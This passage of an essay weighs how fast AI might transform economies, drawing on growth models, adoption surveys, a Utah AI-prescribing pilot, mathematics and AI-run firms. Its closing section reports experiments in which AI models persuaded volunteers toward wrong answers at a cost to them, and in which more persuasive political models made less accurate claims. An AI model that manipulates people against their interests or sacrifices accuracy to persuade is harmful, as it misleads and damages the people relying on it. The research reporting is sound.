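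An economy that grows by 2% a year takes 35 years to double, so doubling output soon after the arrival of AI would be one of the largest economic changes on record. It would be modest only compared with the far larger change people might expect from a hundredfold rise in intelligence.

Real economies fall somewhere between the two columns, and their position shifts over time. A city short of taxi drivers can't make up for the shortage with better planning this week, but it may be able to do so with self-driving cars in ten years. Someone who thinks intelligence is the main driver can therefore argue that people would soon use plentiful intelligence to reduce the need for the scarce inputs. How fast that happens depends on how fast the substitutes can be built, and therefore on diffusion.

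### What explosive growth requires

Economists have worked out the conditions under which growth would break through these limits. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, reviews this research and concludes that output forecasts vary radically with their assumptions.

In a 2025 paper, Pascual Restrepo calls the work that is essential to growth "bottleneck work." If AI and robots can do all of it, output rises in proportion to computing power, and the supply of people no longer limits the economy. People might keep jobs that the rest of the economy doesn't depend on, such as performing music, because customers prefer a human. The economist Charles Jones compares an economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest links. If even a few essential tasks are hard to automate, they limit growth, and the gains arrive gradually as each one is automated.

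Machines must also be able to build more machines. Suppose that a stock of machines produces goods worth 40% of its own value each year, that the owners reinvest half of this, and that 10% of the machines wear out. The stock then grows by

0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1

or 10% a year, and the economy doubles about every seven years. Today's economies can't sustain this because extra machines eventually run out of people to operate them.

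That growth would be astonishingly fast, but it would be steady. For growth to be explosive, the rate itself has to keep rising, so the machines must improve as well as multiply. If better designs doubled what each machine produces, the stock would grow by

0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3

or 30% a year, and would double in under three years. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, in a survey first published in 2023, separate these possibilities. Automating the production of goods can raise the growth rate to a new level, while automating research can make it keep rising. Whether it does depends on whether the returns to research are high enough, which nobody has yet measured precisely.

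Hanson (1998) argues in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that investment is normally limited because people would rather spend much of their money now than wait. If returns were high enough, they would invest nearly everything, and only the world's total wealth would set a limit. A new technology would have to raise returns enormously to bring this about. From historical trends alone, Hanson expected the change in roughly another century and a half.

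These conditions clarify what the two sides disagree about. An AI that proves theorems but can't lay cables or run a mine meets only part of the first condition. Cheap, capable robots would matter as much for explosive growth as a further rise in intelligence.

### Use, output and jobs so far

Surveys show that many Americans use AI but spend little of their work time on it. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. According to Narayanan's slides for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, it took up 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. A year later, the three economists put the figures at about 55% of adults and 5.7% of work hours. Businesses have been slower to adopt it. At the end of 2025, fewer than one in five American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI.

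Users reported savings that came to about 1.6% of all work hours. Spread over the nearly three years since ChatGPT's release, that is

1.6 / 3 ≈ 0.5% a year

if people turned all the saved time into extra output, which they probably didn't. National productivity growth often moves by more than that from one year to the next for other reasons, so official figures can neither confirm nor rule out a gain of this size.

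The evidence on jobs is mixed. Ruan reports that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark with official records and found rapid adoption of chatbots but little effect on earnings or hours. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found in American payroll data that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Both results can be true, because employers may stop hiring beginners long before they cut the pay or hours of established staff. High interest rates and a slump in hiring at technology companies may also explain part of the American decline, although Brynjolfsson's team tried to allow for such shocks.

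These figures all describe 2025 or earlier, when models could do much less on their own, so they are good evidence about chatbots that help with emails and code but not about agents that can finish a day's work. Measured productivity may also mislead at first. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a "J-curve", in which firms spend heavily on retraining and reorganisation before the benefits appear. American statistics from 1910, for example, would have been a poor guide to electricity's effects in the 1920s.

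In a November talk to historians, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) argued that people are adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable. That may be right about how individuals use chatbots in their daily lives, but it is harder to say the same about mathematics.

### Acne and theorems

Two events of October 2026 show how much the pace of change can vary. On 5 October, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatment to new patients without a doctor's visit. Under the rules described in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review), the AI may choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and a doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, doctors review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample.

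Acne is common and seldom dangerous, and choosing a cream for it doesn't require much intelligence. The restrictions exist because mistakes can hurt patients and because the law gives doctors the power to prescribe. A much more intelligent AI would have to start under the same rules. But Utah based the thresholds on the number of patients, so a popular service could pass the first two stages within months. The state had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. Institutions can therefore slow a technology without holding it back for decades, if they decide in advance what evidence they require.

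Mathematicians felt the effects of AI much sooner. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

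Nearly every obstacle in Narayanan's table is small in mathematics. Mathematicians don't need a licence to use a proof, failed attempts harm nobody, and a computer can check the successful ones. New capability therefore reached mathematicians almost at once.

The survey measures young mathematicians' expectations, though, not job losses. Worried people may also have been more likely to answer. Even if machines find most of the proofs, universities may still hire mathematicians to teach and to explain results. Some of the field's institutions have begun to respond. Three computer scientists are asking colleagues how FOCS, one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, should change, according to the introduction to Braverman's *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026). Braverman describes a mood of fascination and unease, and urges mathematicians to ask what they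 want to happen to their subject, not only what will happen to it.

### A worker instead of a tool

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor think electricity is the wrong comparison. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, points out that earlier technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their plans, while AI can do the work itself after a short instruction. It also argues that slow adoption reveals more about institutions than about AI, and that a slow transformation can still be unlike any before it.

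If AI can act as a worker, some of the usual delays should shrink. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy electric motors and find someone to redesign the plant around them. A capable AI could study a firm's procedures, train its staff and write the software to connect itself to the firm's systems. Firms also already have job descriptions, managers and trial periods for taking on new workers. But reliability would still matter, because an AI that fails unpredictably would be a bad employee for the same reason it is a bad tool.

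Start-ups designed around AI may also take customers from established companies that won't reorganise to use it. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses an argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities that AI may improve itself rapidly while institutions adopt it slowly. "Schumpeterian displacement" refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described how new firms with better methods drive old ones out of business.

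Even this takes time. Suppose that AI-run firms begin with 0.1% of a market and double their share every year. After nine years they have

0.1% × 2⁹ ≈ 51%

which is much faster than electrification but far from instant. It would be quicker in software, where a firm can serve a million more customers by renting computers, and slower in housing or medicine, where it needs land, staff or permits.

Narayanan argues that people shouldn't allow AI-run firms. He thinks a world in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be a disaster for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI had good aims. This may be a good reason to pass laws against such firms, but it is weaker as a forecast. A company that can make more money by handing decisions to AI has a motive to do so, and its competitors may feel that they have to follow. Whether governments would stop these companies depends on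 power, which greater intelligence alone doesn't determine.

### Predicting elections and changing minds

Narayanan and Kapoor think human ability is already close to the limit in many fields, because some events are too random for anyone to foresee. They therefore predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes them as already false or soon to be.

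Better prediction and persuasion could both speed up change. A firm that could foresee events much better than its rivals would quickly grow rich, and an AI that could persuade anyone of anything would have little trouble winning over reluctant customers and regulators.

Researchers score forecasts by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported an average score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, and 0.101 for the best language model it had tested. The models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. The institute projected that they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range of December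 2025 to January 2028.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast meaningfully better than trained human teams. As of late 2025 the prediction still held, but only narrowly, and models have improved greatly since. To refute it, AI would have to clearly outperform the teams, not just match them. The test would be unfair to critics of the prediction if the teams could use the best AI forecaster, because they could then copy its answers.

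The prediction about persuasion looks shakier. In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, volunteers earned money for correct quiz answers while a person or an AI model tried to steer them towards a particular answer. The people earned a bonus for success. Volunteers picked the answer the AI argued for about 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for the human persuaders. When the AI argued for wrong answers, volunteers lost money by listening to it.

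That is persuasion against people's own interests, though the losses were tiny. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, whereas the prediction was about trained persuaders. An experienced salesman or fraudster might have done better.

Larger studies found real but limited effects. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain and found that the techniques that made models more persuasive about politics also tended to make their claims less accurate. In a separate American experiment before the 2024 election, a conversation with an AI that favoured Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters towards her by about four points on a 100-point scale. A shift of that size could matter in a close election, but persuading a medical regulator not to require a trial would take far more, and the people in these experiments had agreed to listen.
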